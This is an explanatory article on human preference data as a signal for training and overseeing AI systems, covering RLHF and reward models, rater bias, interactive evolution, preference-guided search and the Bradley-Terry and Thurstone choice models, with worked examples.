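# Human preference as a training and oversight signal, and the biases that distort it

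## Why human choices are used to train and check systems

Human preference data are records of people choosing between outputs of a computer system. For example, someone reads two summaries of the same article, or watches two clips of the same simulated robot, and marks the better one. Developers of language models, image generators and robots collect thousands of these choices. They use them to train a system to produce more of what people chose, and to judge how good a finished system is.

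Developers use human choices to train and check AI systems because for many tasks nobody can write the goal down. A few lines of code can detect checkmate in chess, but not a good summary, a natural way of walking or a pleasing picture. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The designer would have to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly fits the intention often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. Most people could still tell which of two attempts went better. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture by Lambert on training language models, makes the same point with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different AI model. There is no answer key for marking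 the poems, but readers can still say which one they prefer.

### Four ways of conveying a goal

A person can write a formula for the goal, demonstrate it, score attempts at it, or compare attempts with each other.

A formula takes thought to design but almost no effort to use, since a computer can apply it millions of times. However, it leaves out a lot. The usual formula for summaries has been ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Earlier work had found that ROUGE, averaged over many documents, ranks whole summarising systems reliably. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) looked at 2,500 individual summaries and found that ROUGE could hardly pick out the ones that people liked. Training rewards summaries one at a time, so it depends on these unreliable individual scores.

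A demonstration takes more work than a comparison, because somebody has to do the task well, but it gives the model more information, because it is a complete example of success. Some tasks can't be demonstrated. For example, no person can show a robot with a very unhuman body how to move. Even when people can demonstrate a task, imitation has a weakness. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the usual training objective for imitation doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym, and that it trains the model to copy poor examples as well as good ones. They trained one model on comparisons and compared it with a model ten times larger that had only imitated. Judges preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for the larger model. Length complicates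 these results, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. When the team compared two larger models of equal size, length explained about a third of the gap.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the method works partly because people only have to score or compare answers, and telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Lambert gives this as one of the main reasons. Collecting these judgments is still expensive, and Lambert treats a data contract of about $500,000 as a small one. Unlike a comparison, a score requires a scale with a top and a bottom. People use scales differently, and the same person may grow harsher over an afternoon.

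*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned to a scoring or a comparing version of the same task. Numerical estimates of the distances between cities implied the wrong order 46% of the time, while people asked only which distance was longer were wrong 17% of the time. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks. The advantage was smallest for advertising taglines, which are the closest of the seven to the outputs of a language model. The taglines had no correct answer, so the experimenters measured how often people disagreed with each other, which was 29% of the time when comparing and 31% when scoring.

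A comparison also provides only one bit of information, much less than a score from 0 to 100, so it is worth using only if its error rate is low enough. It shows which item is better, but not how good either one is. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between experts was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it remained higher for comparisons when the team equalised the number of judgments. But to recover a meaningful scale of quality, the team had to bring back the ratings on which the experts agreed most.

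*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats all these methods as choices. A demonstrator picks one behaviour out of all those possible, a judge picks one of two, and even the designer of a formula picks it from many. Each choice is then evidence about the same underlying goal.

### From one choice to a changed system

Suppose someone who has taken ibuprofen every day for two weeks for a sore back starts having stomach pain and asks an AI system whether to keep taking it. The system produces two answers. Answer A is short and warm, and says that stomach upset is common with ibuprofen and that many people take it with food. Answer B advises stopping the drug and speaking to a doctor or pharmacist because ibuprofen can cause ulcers. It also says that black stools are a sign of bleeding that needs urgent care.

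A rater is anyone who compares or scores outputs, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. When a rater reads two answers to a question and picks the better one, that judgment is called a comparison. A single comparison changes very little, so developers collect many of them (Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832) and train a separate neural network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number. Training adjusts the model until the answers that raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the answers they rejected. This training uses a statistical rule called the Bradley-Terry model, which links the gap between two answers' numbers to the probability that a rater picks one over the other.

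The system that wrote the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. For each question, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer. It answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. When someone later asks about a different painkiller, the system is more likely to mention the warning signs, even though no rater saw that question.

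The reward model scores behavior in place of the rater, so people need to judge only a small share of it. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of what the system did. A simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. The reward model also carries raters' mistakes over to cases they never judged. If raters had picked answer A because it was soothing, the reward model would have learned to score soothing answers higher, including on questions about chest pain.

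### Training and oversight

Developers use human choices to change a system during training, while in oversight a developer or regulator hopes to learn from those choices whether the system is acceptable. The two uses look alike on the screen because, as Lambert notes, a company that shows users two answers side by side may use their choices to train the next model or only to compare models. Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of different models, has built a business on measurement alone, with annualised revenue reaching about $100 million in 2026, according to Lambert's lecture.

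Training can work with fairly weak raters. The chosen answer only has to be better than the one beside it, and a model can learn something from a pair in which both answers are wrong. Occasional mistakes also do limited harm. Christiano and colleagues designed their reward model on the assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time. In their simulated robot tasks, human choices ranged from half as efficient to fully as efficient as error-free choices that a program computed from the true score, depending on the task.

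Oversight requires more of human judgments than training does, partly because a comparison shows which answer is better but not whether either is acceptable. If two answers about ibuprofen both leave out the risk of bleeding, one of them still wins. Rare faults also matter more in oversight. One dangerous answer in a thousand hardly changes an average, but it may determine whether anyone should release the system. To catch that answer, a rater has to notice a false statement or a missing warning, which takes knowledge that isn't needed to pick the more pleasant answer. If the system has already been trained on raters' choices, that training will have removed many of the faults raters dislike, and the remaining faults are likely to include ones raters don't see.

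In an earlier summarisation project on which Stiennon and colleagues built, the raters thought the trained model's summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. The raters' choices had worked as a training signal, since the model produced what they liked, but had failed as a check on quality. The problem was noticed only because a second group applied a different standard. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their own raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers. The raters ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). This is good evidence that the raters had learned the researchers' standard, but it does not show that the standard was right. The researchers themselves disagreed on about a quarter of the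 pairs.

### What a choice is evidence of

The person with the sore back may well prefer answer A when it is late at night and they are hoping for good news. The same person would probably prefer B after learning about ulcers and having an hour to think. Neither preference determines which answer is best for them, because that depends on facts about their stomach. Truth doesn't determine it either, since every statement in answer A is true and A is still the worse advice.

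Researchers distinguish kinds of preference in several ways. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, separate the preferences that a procedure elicits, preferences about one's own welfare, and judgments that take everything into account, including other people. They imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes, which would be a fair guide to their enjoyment but not to whether anybody should build the model. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences exist at several levels, from passing wishes to long-term commitments, and that people partly form them while using the system, so it is unclear which level should count. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues for counting what people want on reflection, which it says is a system that is accurate rather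 than flattering. That is plausible, but a single click between two answers does not measure what people want on reflection.

Anyone who uses such clicks as a guide relies on three assumptions, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, set out:

- The rater has a preference between the two outputs, and is not just pressing a button because the task requires an answer.
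- The task captures that preference. If the instructions ask for the more "helpful" answer, one rater may look for information and another for emotional support.
- When raters disagree, combining their answers recovers what the developer wanted to know.

The assumptions hold reasonably well when raters understand the criterion in the same way, have stable views and use an interface that does not bias their answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not claim that they always fail. Many tasks with a clear difference in quality probably meet these conditions, but questions about political neutrality, harm or emotional support are much less likely to.

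Random error and systematic bias both distort human choices, but collecting more data corrects only random error. Random error is unrelated to anything in the outputs. If one rater in ten clicks without reading, the stray clicks fall on both sides, and over a thousand comparisons the better answer still wins. Systematic bias is a tendency to favour some feature of the outputs. If most raters lean towards whichever answer sounds kinder, collecting more comparisons gives a more precise measure of which answer sounds kinder, rather than which is better.

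However, a tendency in people's choices is a bias only relative to what those choices are meant to measure. A preference for kind answers distorts a test of medical accuracy, but it is part of what the developer wants to measure in a test of bedside manner.

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the field's dominant answer to that question, which they call "preferentist", is wrong. On this view, human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, and acting rationally means maximising expected utility, where utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers each outcome. An AI system is then aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences, and with many people if it satisfies their preferences added together. This attitude seems common. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites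 a review of 94 papers on value alignment, 82% of which treated preferences as a stand-in for values.

One objection to learning from preferences is that a preference only ranks two options and doesn't include the reasons for the ranking. A rater who chose answer B may have chosen it because it was accurate, or because it was longer and looked more thorough. The choice is the same in both cases, but the two reasons lead to different choices on the next question. People form their preferences from reasons and values such as honesty or health, and a system that learns only the preferences doesn't learn what they were based on.

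People cannot always put their values on one scale. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not consider them equal. A reward model still has to give each option a number. Preferences also change, sometimes by adapting to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and satisfying people's adapted preferences may not help them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with preferences. The people the system affects would negotiate those standards.

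The main reply is that preferences are evidence about values and were never meant to define them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes deciding what the target should be from finding out what people want. Comparisons can help with the second and leave the first open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supply a good part of this reply themselves. They observe that a rater who picks the more harmless of two answers is usually judging them against a standard rather than reporting a personal taste, and that a machine can learn an approximation of that standard from the rater's choices. They also accept that a single score per output is reasonable in narrow tasks, such as help with mathematics homework, where people are willing to trade one value against another.

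The reply seems right as far as it goes, and no other view allows a rater to be mistaken. If choices defined what people want, the rater who picked answer A could not have been wrong. But whoever collects the choices then has to show that they track the standard. Replacing preferences with standards does not remove that requirement, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still use human judgments of good assistance to teach a system the standard of a good assistant, and a soothing answer can mislead those judgments too. Training makes the problem worse. Even if the developer regards the choices as evidence, training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, and the standard behind the choices is not part of that calculation.

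## Choosing outputs directly: interactive evolution and preference-guided search

People steered computer programs by picking their favourite outputs long before anyone trained a reward model on such choices. In interactive evolution, the oldest and simplest of these methods, a person directly chooses which candidates survive. A mistaken choice affects only the current search, and the person can correct it in the next round. But the person has to keep looking and choosing for as long as the search runs.

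### The selection loop

Suppose someone wants a pattern for a curtain. A program draws 16 random patterns, each from a short list of numbers that sets features such as stripe width and colour. The person clicks the patterns they like. The program then draws 16 new patterns by changing some of the favourites' numbers at random (mutation) and mixing the numbers of two favourites (crossover). Each round is called a generation, and the person keeps picking until a pattern is good enough. Ordinary evolutionary search runs the same loop but uses a formula, the fitness function, in place of the person.

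Takagi's survey *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2001) traces the field to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in 1986 described a program that drew branching figures called biomorphs. A biomorph's genes set the number and angles of its branches. Dawkins repeatedly picked a figure and let the program mutate its genes, eventually producing insect-like shapes. In the early 1990s the computer artist Karl Sims evolved mathematical formulas that calculated each pixel of a picture, so a mutation could change the structure of the picture as well as its settings. At Sims's 1993 exhibit *Genetic Images*, visitors stood in front of displays to select the pictures that would produce the next generation.

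Takagi reviewed about 250 papers on uses such as fitting hearing aids and drawing suspects' faces. In one study, people lit a computer-generated figure to create a particular impression, either by hand or by interactive evolution. Interactive evolution helped people with little or no experience of lighting design, but it didn't significantly help experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and could set the lights directly.

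The website Picbreeder opened in 2007 and let anyone evolve pictures in a browser. A small neural network draws each picture and can gain new parts over generations, so the pictures can become more complex (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011, *Picbreeder*). By August 2010 the site held over 7,500 published images, including recognisable faces, animals and landscapes.

### Comparing two candidates at a time

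Choosing from a panel means keeping many candidates in mind at once. Takagi and Pallez (2009), in *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution*, proposed showing only two. Their method builds on differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates, each a list of numbers. In its basic form, one generation repeats these steps for every candidate x:

1. Pick three other candidates, a, b and c.
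2. Calculate a new list v = a + F(b − c), where F is a fixed weight such as 0.5.
3. Build a challenger u by taking each number from v with a set probability, and otherwise from x.
4. Show x and u to the person, keep the one they prefer and discard the other.

Suppose each candidate is a hearing-aid setting with one number each for bass, middle and treble, and x is (2, 5, 4). If a is (3, 4, 6), b is (6, 2, 5) and c is (2, 4, 5), then v is (5, 3, 6). If the challenger takes its bass and treble from v and its middle from x, it is (5, 5, 6). The person listens to x and the challenger and keeps one. As the surviving candidates become more alike, b − c shrinks, so the search automatically takes smaller steps.

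Takagi and Pallez used a variant in which *a* is always the best candidate so far. A person using this variant would have to point out the best candidate, because choices between each candidate and its challenger don't reveal which one it is. Picking *a* at random makes this unnecessary.

Comparing two candidates is easier than scoring a panel partly because the person doesn't need a scale. As Takagi's survey notes, nobody can reliably tell a 62 from a 63 out of 100, and trying to is tiring. In tests with users, scales of five or seven levels significantly reduced fatigue. Panels of sounds or films are especially hard to score because people have to compare each item with their memory of the others. However, differential evolution with 16 candidates requires 16 comparisons per generation, and it isn't obvious that making them is less tiring than scoring one panel.

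Takagi and Pallez considered it obvious that their method reduces user fatigue, so they tested only how fast it searches. They replaced the person with a program that judged candidates by a function with four overlapping peaks. With 16 candidates, their method became significantly better than the other methods after about 10 generations when each candidate consisted of three numbers, but only after about 40 when it consisted of five, seven or ten. Most people would have stopped before 40 generations, so the experiment gives little reason to expect faster results with real users, except on very simple tasks.

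### How much a person can convey

Users of interactive evolution typically judge 10 to 20 candidates per generation and stop after 10 to 20 generations. Screen size limits the number of candidates, as does the user's memory if the candidates are sounds. Fatigue limits the number of generations.

These limits cap the information a person can give the program. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one candidate out of 16 conveys at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so 20 generations convey at most 80 bits. Takagi and Pallez stored each number in 12 bits, so their ten-number task has 2¹²⁰ possible settings, and 80 bits are not enough to single out one of them.

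Takagi points out that the goal in practice is an area rather than a single point, because people cannot tell nearby settings apart. If someone can distinguish only eight levels of each of the ten numbers, 30 bits are enough to specify them all. The interface also affects how much a person can convey. Someone who may select any number of the 16 candidates can convey up to 16 bits per generation, as can someone who makes 16 separate comparisons, though both take more effort than a single click. All these figures are upper limits, since a predictable or careless choice conveys less.

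### Fatigue and changing criteria

Direct measurements of fatigue are less clear than the rule of 10 to 20 generations suggests. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures* (2024), people judged software architecture designs and then rated survey statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 8 (completely agree). They mostly agreed that they had paid more attention at the beginning (5.13), but were less inclined to say that the session had been too long (3.44). The time they spent on each design fell during the session. They may have been losing interest, but they had also learned to read the designs faster.

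Picbreeder users evolved a published image for a median of 11 generations in one session. The mean was about 20, so a minority of users were evidently willing to continue for much longer. These figures exclude abandoned sessions, and Secretan and colleagues report that most visitors showed little interest in evolving anything.

People's criteria also change while they choose. Takagi warns that users rate candidates relative to others in the same generation, so the same picture may get a different score later. Suga, Ogata and Sugano (2008) found in *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation* that people's preferences changed easily while they interacted with a robot. Takagi cites simulations, based on measured fluctuations in human judgment, that found little effect on the search. This suggests that random error around a fixed goal does little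 harm, but it doesn't show what happens when the goal itself changes.

Some researchers think that a moving goal can be an advantage. Their argument starts from deception, where a formula that rewards resemblance to the goal leads the search away from it. In a maze, for example, the way out may begin by leading away from the exit, and a program that rewards closeness to the exit will get stuck in dead ends. Novelty search drops the goal and rewards whatever behaves differently from what came before. It scores a candidate x by its average distance to the k most similar behaviours found so far:

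ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the i-th most similar behaviour. For a robot in a maze, the behaviour can be the robot's final position. However, novelty search can fail to find a solution when behaviours can differ in too many ways.

Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, argue that people can supply the missing direction because they notice when something unexpected looks promising and follow it. They cite a picture of a skull that Picbreeder users evolved in 74 generations without planning to. When researchers made the skull an explicit target for the same algorithm, 20 automated runs of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it.

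This comparison is less striking than it sounds. The users only had to find some interesting picture, while the automated runs had to find the skull, which researchers chose as the target after users had found it. The result is still good evidence that resemblance to a target can be a poor guide, but it doesn't show that people would have found the skull if they had been looking for it.

Woolley and Stanley's own experiment is a fairer test. Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms evolved controllers for a robot navigating mazes. At each step they selected promising behaviours and chose between ordinary variation, a short novelty search and automatic optimisation. On the harder maze they needed 7,481 evaluations on average, against 33,320 for novelty search alone. A formula that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in only 4 of 30 runs. Because the users could see the maze, the experimenters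 also tried a formula that rewarded progress along the correct route, which still needed 26,954 evaluations. The users made about 32 choices per solution, which took less than seven minutes including the computer's work.

The experiment shows that a few human choices can help a great deal when a program explores between them. It is weaker evidence about changing criteria, since everyone was trying to reach the same exit throughout. Changing one's mind seems most likely to help when there is no fixed target, as in art. If someone fitting a hearing aid changes their mind, their early choices may have favoured the wrong settings.

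### What the remedies give up

Picbreeder reduced fatigue by dividing the work among users, who could take any published image and continue evolving it as a separate branch. As a result, the average published image had about 151 generations behind it, far more than one person would have completed alone. If users made one pick from a panel of 15 in each generation, those picks carried at most about 590 bits of information. Separate branches also avoided the bland compromises that can result when users with conflicting tastes vote on a single line of descent.

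The number of generations behind an image on the site was only weakly correlated with its rating (0.088). The top-rated images averaged about 154 generations, hardly more than the rest. Secretan and colleagues point out that only about 2% of the top-rated images had evolved within 20 generations, but this is weak evidence that longer evolution makes better pictures, because nearly all the images on the site had evolved for many generations.

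Sharing also means that nobody controls the whole search, which is fine for a gallery but not for someone who wants a particular picture. Sharing depends on keen volunteers too. The ten users who published most, about 2% of those registered, produced over half of the top-rated images. Games have attracted larger groups, such as the more than 1,000 players of *Galactic Arms Race* who evolved 379,081 weapons in two months, according to lecture slides from UT Austin.

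A second remedy is to train a model to predict the user's ratings. In one system that Takagi describes, a program predicted ratings for 200 new candidates from their similarity to those the user had already rated, and showed only the ten with the highest predictions. A reward model does a similar job on a much larger scale. The early rating predictors were disappointing, however. One that arranged candidates in order of predicted rating performed well in simulation but did not significantly reduce fatigue when people used it.

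A model that stands in for the user also makes the user's control less immediate. Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023), in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*, note that such a model may adapt slowly to the user's latest choice or follow it too closely. Their own program uses the choices directly, without modelling the user. It arranges floor plans for a flat on a map, according to how compact the rooms are and how square the corners are, and keeps the best plan found in each cell. The user picks one of four plans from a small window on the map, and the program centres the window on that plan and searches from there. This explored less of the map than an unguided search but found plans closer to the user's preferences. The experiment used simulated users with fixed preferences, so it didn't include fatigue or changes of mind.

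In *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user fatigue in IEC*, Pallez, Collard and colleagues (2007) wanted to replace clicking with gaze, treating the candidates people looked at longest as the best. They tried the idea with a mouse instead of an eye-tracker and reported no quantitative results. People also stare at things because they are odd or ugly, so although gaze saves effort, it is probably a less accurate signal of preference than clicking.

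### Searching inside a generative model

Most random changes to a picture make it worse, so users make many of their choices just to reject bad results. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) used a generative adversarial network to avoid this. The network's generator learns to turn lists of random numbers into pictures that a second part of the network cannot distinguish from real ones. Once trained on pictures of shoes, the generator turns almost any list into something like a shoe. The user searches the space of possible lists, called the latent space.

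In their system, 20 numbers determined each picture, and the user saw 20 pictures at a time. The user selected any with a desired trait and set the strength of mutation with a slider. The program then mutated the selected pictures, mixed pairs of them to fill most of the next panel, and added at least two random pictures so that new traits kept appearing.

Sixteen volunteers tried to recreate a shoe and then a face, using at least ten generations for each. They rated their success, on a scale from 1 to 5, at 3.8 for shoes and 2.2 for faces. They then picked the best from a shuffled set of all the pictures they had selected. The best face came on average 79% of the way through the session, which suggests that the faces were still improving. The best shoe came on average 56% of the way through, and volunteers said they had found their shoe within a few generations.

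The two tasks differed in difficulty and in where the targets came from. The generator had produced the target shoes, so it could certainly draw them, but the volunteers chose their target faces from elsewhere. The generator may have been unable to produce some of those faces, however well the volunteers chose among its outputs. The study also had no comparison group using an older method, so it doesn't show how much the latent space helped.

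More than half the volunteers collected pictures with different traits, such as the right hair and the right face shape, and hoped the program would combine them. Many asked for a way to save their best picture, because mutation could spoil it, and without one they avoided risky choices. Bontrager and colleagues also warn against using the system to draw suspects without extensive testing, since the faces on the screen could alter a witness's memory. The program would then be changing the judgment it relies on, and more choices wouldn't correct the error.

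Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, applied the approach to a network trained to produce creative images and had groups of people evaluate the results. Someone who asks an image generator for four pictures, picks one and requests variations of it follows much the same loop. With a language model, the candidates could be advertising taglines, and the user can also say what they liked about the one they chose, which a click alone doesn't show.

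### Choosing the most informative pair

Interactive evolution generates new candidates largely by chance, so it may present users with a choice whose outcome is already fairly clear. Two families of methods instead calculate which candidates to show.

In a dueling bandit problem, a program tries to find the best option in a fixed set while showing people as few poor ones as possible. In each round, it shows a person two options and learns only which one they preferred.

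Suppose a company is choosing between three synthetic voices. Voice A has beaten B in 14 of 20 comparisons and C in 3 of 5. A simple rule adds a margin of 1/√n to each challenger's win rate, where n is the number of comparisons so far. B has won 30% of its comparisons with A, which the margin raises to about 52%. C has won 40%, which the margin raises to about 85%. The program therefore compares A with C next, since B is unlikely to be much better than A and C has been compared with A only five times. The method works best when one option beats every other, which may not happen if different people do the judging.

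Preferential Bayesian optimisation suits settings that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a picture. It assumes that similar settings have similar latent scores, the unobserved numbers that explain people's choices. The program keeps a probability distribution over the scores, usually a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every setting. After each choice, it updates the distribution and picks another pair of settings to compare. Some versions pick the pair that should be most informative, while others also favour settings that are likely to be good.

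As a simplified example of one step, suppose there are three brightness levels, and a user's earlier choices suggest a 10% chance that their ideal is dim, 45% medium and 45% bright. Suppose also that the user picks the level closer to their ideal 90% of the time.

If the program shows dim and medium, it can expect the user to choose medium with probability 0.82, since people who want bright would also choose it. If it shows medium and bright, the probability that the user chooses bright is 0.46. The information expected from a pair is the uncertainty about the answer minus the part that comes from the user's own mistakes:

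- Dim against medium: 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits.
- Medium against bright: 1.00 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

The program shows the medium and bright pictures. If the user chooses bright, the probability that bright is the ideal rises from 45% to 88%, because 0.45 × 0.9 ÷ 0.46 = 0.88. Subtracting the user's mistakes also stops the program from showing two nearly identical pictures, because the answer would be very uncertain only because the user would be guessing.

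Fatigue makes even a well-chosen pair less useful. With two equally likely answers, a user who is right 90% of the time conveys 0.53 bits per choice. If fatigue lowers accuracy to 70%, each choice conveys only 0.12 bits, and the user needs more than four times as many choices to convey the same amount. A program that still assumes 90% accuracy will also become too confident in its conclusions.

Changes of mind cause a problem for the standard forms of preferential Bayesian optimisation, which combine all the choices as evidence about one fixed set of scores. If a user decides halfway through that they want a darker picture, their earlier choices still count in favour of a bright one. Interactive evolution builds each generation from the latest selection, so a user who changes course can start picking different pictures.

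## Turning choices into scores

The Bradley-Terry model is the usual rule for turning choices into latent scores. Psychologists were already using a close relative of it in the 1920s to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the quality of handwriting.

### From choices to a scale

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone started from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two pieces of handwriting on several occasions may not always prefer the same one. Thurstone's explanation, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), was that each piece makes a slightly different impression every time, and the person picks whichever makes the better impression on that occasion. The score of a piece is its typical impression. If impressions follow a bell curve, the proportion of choices shows how far apart two scores are:

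s_A − s_B = x · √(d_A² + d_B² − 2r·d_A·d_B)

x is the proportion of choices for A, converted into standard deviations of a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes 0.67). d_A and d_B measure how much the impressions of A and B vary, and r is the correlation between those impressions. A few proportions are not enough to estimate all of these. The simplest version of the law therefore assumes that every impression varies equally and independently, so the gap depends only on x.

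Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s. It replaces the bell curve with the logistic function σ, which is easier to calculate:

P(A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Under this rule, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters choose A over B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3 = 1.10. If they also choose B over C 75% of the time, that gap is 1.10 too, so A scores 2.20 above C. Bradley-Terry then predicts that raters will choose A over C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Thurstone's simplest version predicts 91%. The two models differ more when choices are nearly unanimous. If both 75% figures were 95%, raters would be expected to choose C over A about once in 360 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and once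 in 2,000 under Thurstone.

Reward models for language use the same rule, with a separate set of scores for each prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the general form as P(y over y′) = F(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where x is the prompt, y and y′ are two responses and r is the learned score. F can be any increasing function for which F(t) = 1 − F(−t). The logistic function gives the Bradley-Terry model, and the bell curve's cumulative distribution gives Thurstone's.

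### Fitting the scores

To fit the model, a program looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. It maximises the log-likelihood, which adds up one term for each comparison:

ℓ = Σ ln σ(s_chosen − s_rejected)

Suppose raters chose A over B in 15 comparisons out of 20. ℓ is −13.9 when the gap between the scores is 0 and −12.5 when the gap is 2. It reaches its maximum of −11.2 at a gap of 1.10. If raters had chosen A all 20 times, there would be no maximum, because a larger gap would always fit a little better. This is a practical problem for language models, since raters often compare a given pair of answers only once. Developers address it partly by having a neural network calculate the scores, so training on one pair also affects the scores of similar answers.

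The log-likelihood depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Comparisons therefore can't determine the zero point. Raters also compare only answers to the same question, so adding a different constant for each question wouldn't change the fit. If one answer about ibuprofen scores 3 and one about tax scores 2, the comparisons alone aren't evidence that the first is better.

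### What the model assumes

In the example with A, B and C, an observed 60% for A over C would contradict the predicted 90%, provided there were enough comparisons to rule out chance. If raters had compared the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores would predict 62% for A over B, 62% for B over C and 73% for A over C, none of which matches the observed rates. The fitting program would still return three scores, so developers would notice the problem only if they checked the predictions against the raters' choices.

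A misfit like this means that at least one of the model's assumptions is false. The broadest assumption is that each output has a place on a single scale, and that people use this scale whenever they judge the output. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a similar assumption in 1971 with pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a small prize, and the other offered a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists Grether and Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but reproduced it. A scale inferred from choices may therefore rank the same items differently from one inferred from prices or ratings.

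The model also rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences* describes the classic attempt to produce them. Each gamble was a card showing a prize and a circle shaded in proportion to the chance of winning. The prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents while the chances rose from 7/24 to 11/24. The chances on neighbouring cards looked almost the same, so people tended to choose the bigger prize. The difference in chances between the first and last cards was obvious, and there people tended to choose the $4.00 gamble.

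Most of Tversky's participants showed this pattern, but he had picked these eight from 18 people because a preliminary session suggested they might. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the results with a more suitable statistical test and found a clear violation for only one of them. One person's choices can therefore form a cycle, but this is probably less common than the experiment's fame suggests. Pooling the choices of people who disagree can also create cycles, even if each person is consistent.

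The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is available. Huber, Payne and Puto showed in 1982 that adding a decoy, an option clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B, can increase the share of people who choose A. Such effects matter most when raters rank several outputs at once, but showing only two doesn't fully prevent them. Simonson and Tversky found in 1992 that people's choice between two products depended on which products they had seen earlier. A rater who has just read five terrible answers may likewise judge the next pair differently.

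Finally, the model assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the gap between scores. An example credited to the statistician Leonard Savage shows why this is doubtful. A child can't decide between a pony and a bicycle. Adding a bell to the bicycle hardly helps, so the bell must add very little to the bicycle's score. The model then predicts that the child will be almost equally undecided between the bicycle with the bell and the one without it, but the child will choose the one with the bell. Similarly, two answers that differ only by a spelling mistake are easy to compare, while two good answers written in different styles are hard to compare even if one is much better.

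Thurstone knew that noise could vary from item to item. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives a hypothetical example with three specimens, A, B and C. People's impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as their impressions of A, and their impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as their impressions of B. People choose B over A 71% of the time and C over B 71% of the time, but the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. The Bradley-Terry model would make the two gaps equal. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone offered a criterion for deciding whether data justify assuming equal noise.

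### Judging behaviour over time

When raters compare clips of a robot instead of written answers, researchers have to decide how to score a clip. Most use the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards the robot collects during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge clips by something other than this sum.

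Suppose a van loses one point for every step it takes and its destination is five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. The partial return is −2 in both, so the standard model predicts that people will choose at random. Most people would surely pick the clip in which the van goes the right way. Knox and colleagues propose scoring each clip by its regret, which measures how far the decisions in it fell short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results, the formula is:

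regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

V is the best total the van can still achieve from a given position. Regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the van that approaches its destination and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the other. The choice rule is still logistic but now gives the clip with lower regret the higher probability, so it predicts people will choose the better clip σ(4) ≈ 98% of the time.

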